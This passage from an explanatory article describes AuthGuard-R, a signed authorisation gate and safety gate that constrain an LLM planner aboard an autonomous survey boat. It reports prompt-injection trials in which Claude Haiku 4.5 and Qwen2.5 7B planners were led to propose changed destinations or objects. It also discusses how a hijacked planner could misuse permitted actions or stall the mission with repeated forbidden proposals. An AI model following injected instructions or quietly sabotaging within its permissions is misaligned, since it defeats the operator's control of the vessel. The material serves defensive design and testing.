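A separate safety gate then checks whether the action is physically safe at that moment. The action goes ahead only if it passes both gates. For example, surveying the wrong area would fail the authorisation gate, and surveying the right area at full speed across a shoal would fail the safety gate.

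Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised action past the first gate is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding two missions with the same hash. Both chances are negligible with current methods. AuthGuard-R could also use ML-DSA, a signature scheme that the US agency NIST has standardised and that is meant to withstand future quantum computers, but its signatures would be longer.

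This proof also assumes that the gate's program is correct, that the vehicle's estimate of its position is accurate, and that the record matches what the operator wanted. If the operator signs the wrong survey area, the gate will enforce it. The gate also needs a list of missions that have ended, or an attacker could present an old one again. Restoring a snapshot after an infection could erase that list, so the boat should store it where restoring a snapshot can't change it.

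### How much the AuthGuard-R test shows

The researchers tested the gate with two language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. Each planner received its task and an injected message from an untrusted source, such as a printed note or a speech transcript, but not the signed record. The messages were designed to change the destination, the object or another protected field. In half the trials the wording came from fixed templates, and in the other half a second model revised it after seeing the planner's response.

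| Planner | Attack | Planner followed the change | Gate rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The planners differed widely. Haiku resisted most kinds of attack but accepted a substituted object in all ten fixed trials. The gate's results didn't depend on the planner, as intended. A boat's operator could therefore use a small open model on board without weakening the gate, although a planner that often proposes forbidden actions would be of little use.

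A perfect score means less here than it would for a trained classifier. The gate compares values by fixed rules, so if the record lists Station 101 and the planner proposes Station 103, it will reject the proposal every time. Repeating the trial mainly tests for programming errors. It is harder to tell whether the record covers everything it should, and the designers wrote the records, the attacks and the gate themselves. In an early run, the gate accepted an order to return to base because the record left out the condition that the battery must be low. After the researchers added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. A boat's operator might discover a missing condition only after the boat had carried out an order that the gate should have rejected.

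The test for false alarms used only seven legitimate actions, which the researchers wrote by hand, and the gate accepted all of them. They used no robot or simulator, and call the results preliminary. Their attacks tried to make the planner propose forbidden actions. An attacker who already controls the planner would instead look for harmful actions that the record permits, and the trials didn't measure how many of those exist.

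If the boat's planner is taken over, it could still misuse its permitted actions in several ways, such as surveying the right area in an inefficient order, skipping a strip of seabed or sheltering in fine weather. The designers can reduce the damage by keeping the list of permitted actions short enough to review one by one, as with the eight-value forecast field. They can also have the gate compare the boat's track with the planned survey lines each day and report gaps.

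### When orders change during the mission

If a genuine notice reports that a wreck blocks the way to one of the two shelters, the operator may want the boat to use a third. In AuthGuard-R, the operator signs a new version of the mission and the gate retires the old one. The operator should sign it on a computer ashore, so that the signing key never goes to sea. An attacker may control the modem that receives the new version, but any alteration would invalidate the signature.

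The attacker can still withhold the new orders. On a nine-day mission, the boat could then follow the old version until the end. The operator could limit the delay to a day by requiring a fresh signature every 24 hours, but then a broken modem would also end the mission within a day. A compromise is to give permissions different lifetimes. Permission to survey open water could last all nine days, while permission to enter a narrow harbour channel could lapse unless the operator had renewed it that morning.

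Many changes don't need a new signature if the operator anticipates them. The signed record can list alternatives, such as two approved routes, for the planner to choose from. Each alternative makes the boat more adaptable but gives a hostile planner another option, so the operator should review it the same way as the permitted actions.

Signatures don't help if the attacker has taken over the operator's computer, as Amorim and colleagues assume, because the attacker could then sign a mission to anywhere. Requiring signatures from two people on separate computers makes this harder, and Chepuri and Srivastava allow for such a rule when an action is dangerous. The safety gate should also apply limits that no mission can change. If the minimum depth is fixed in port and the gate has no command for lowering it, even a properly signed order can't run the boat onto a charted rock.

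### When refusals stop the mission

AuthGuard-R rejects an action whenever something is missing, out of date or invalid. This protects the mission from hijacking but makes it easy for an attacker to stall. If a hostile planner proposed 20 forbidden courses a day and the boat waited half an hour for the operator's answer each time, it would lose ten hours of surveying a day, even if every forbidden action were blocked.

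The boat shouldn't wait every time. It could continue on its last approved course if that is still safe, and disconnect the planner after, say, five refusals in an hour. The autopilot would then follow survey lines that the operator had signed and loaded in port. The boat would no longer respond to notices or choose its route intelligently, but it could still complete much of the survey. A simple program could send it to shelter if the barometer fell quickly.

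Chepuri and Srivastava also recommend approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. They warn that if the gate crashes, the controller must never carry out the planner's raw commands. For the boat, the emergency action would be the default the designers chose for that part of the route.

Official US requirements leave a similar choice to the designers. NIST's catalogue of security controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), requires the most critical federal systems to isolate their security functions from everything else and to fail into a known state, which the organisation running the system must choose. The Defense Department's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers weapons rather than survey boats, requires an autonomous weapon to complete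 an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing.

An attacker who controls the modem can block the boat's calls for help, which makes it difficult to get further input. The gate could sign a short status report every six hours, using a key that neither the planner nor the modem software can read. The attacker could block these reports but not forge them. If two in a row failed to arrive, the operator would send someone out to the boat.
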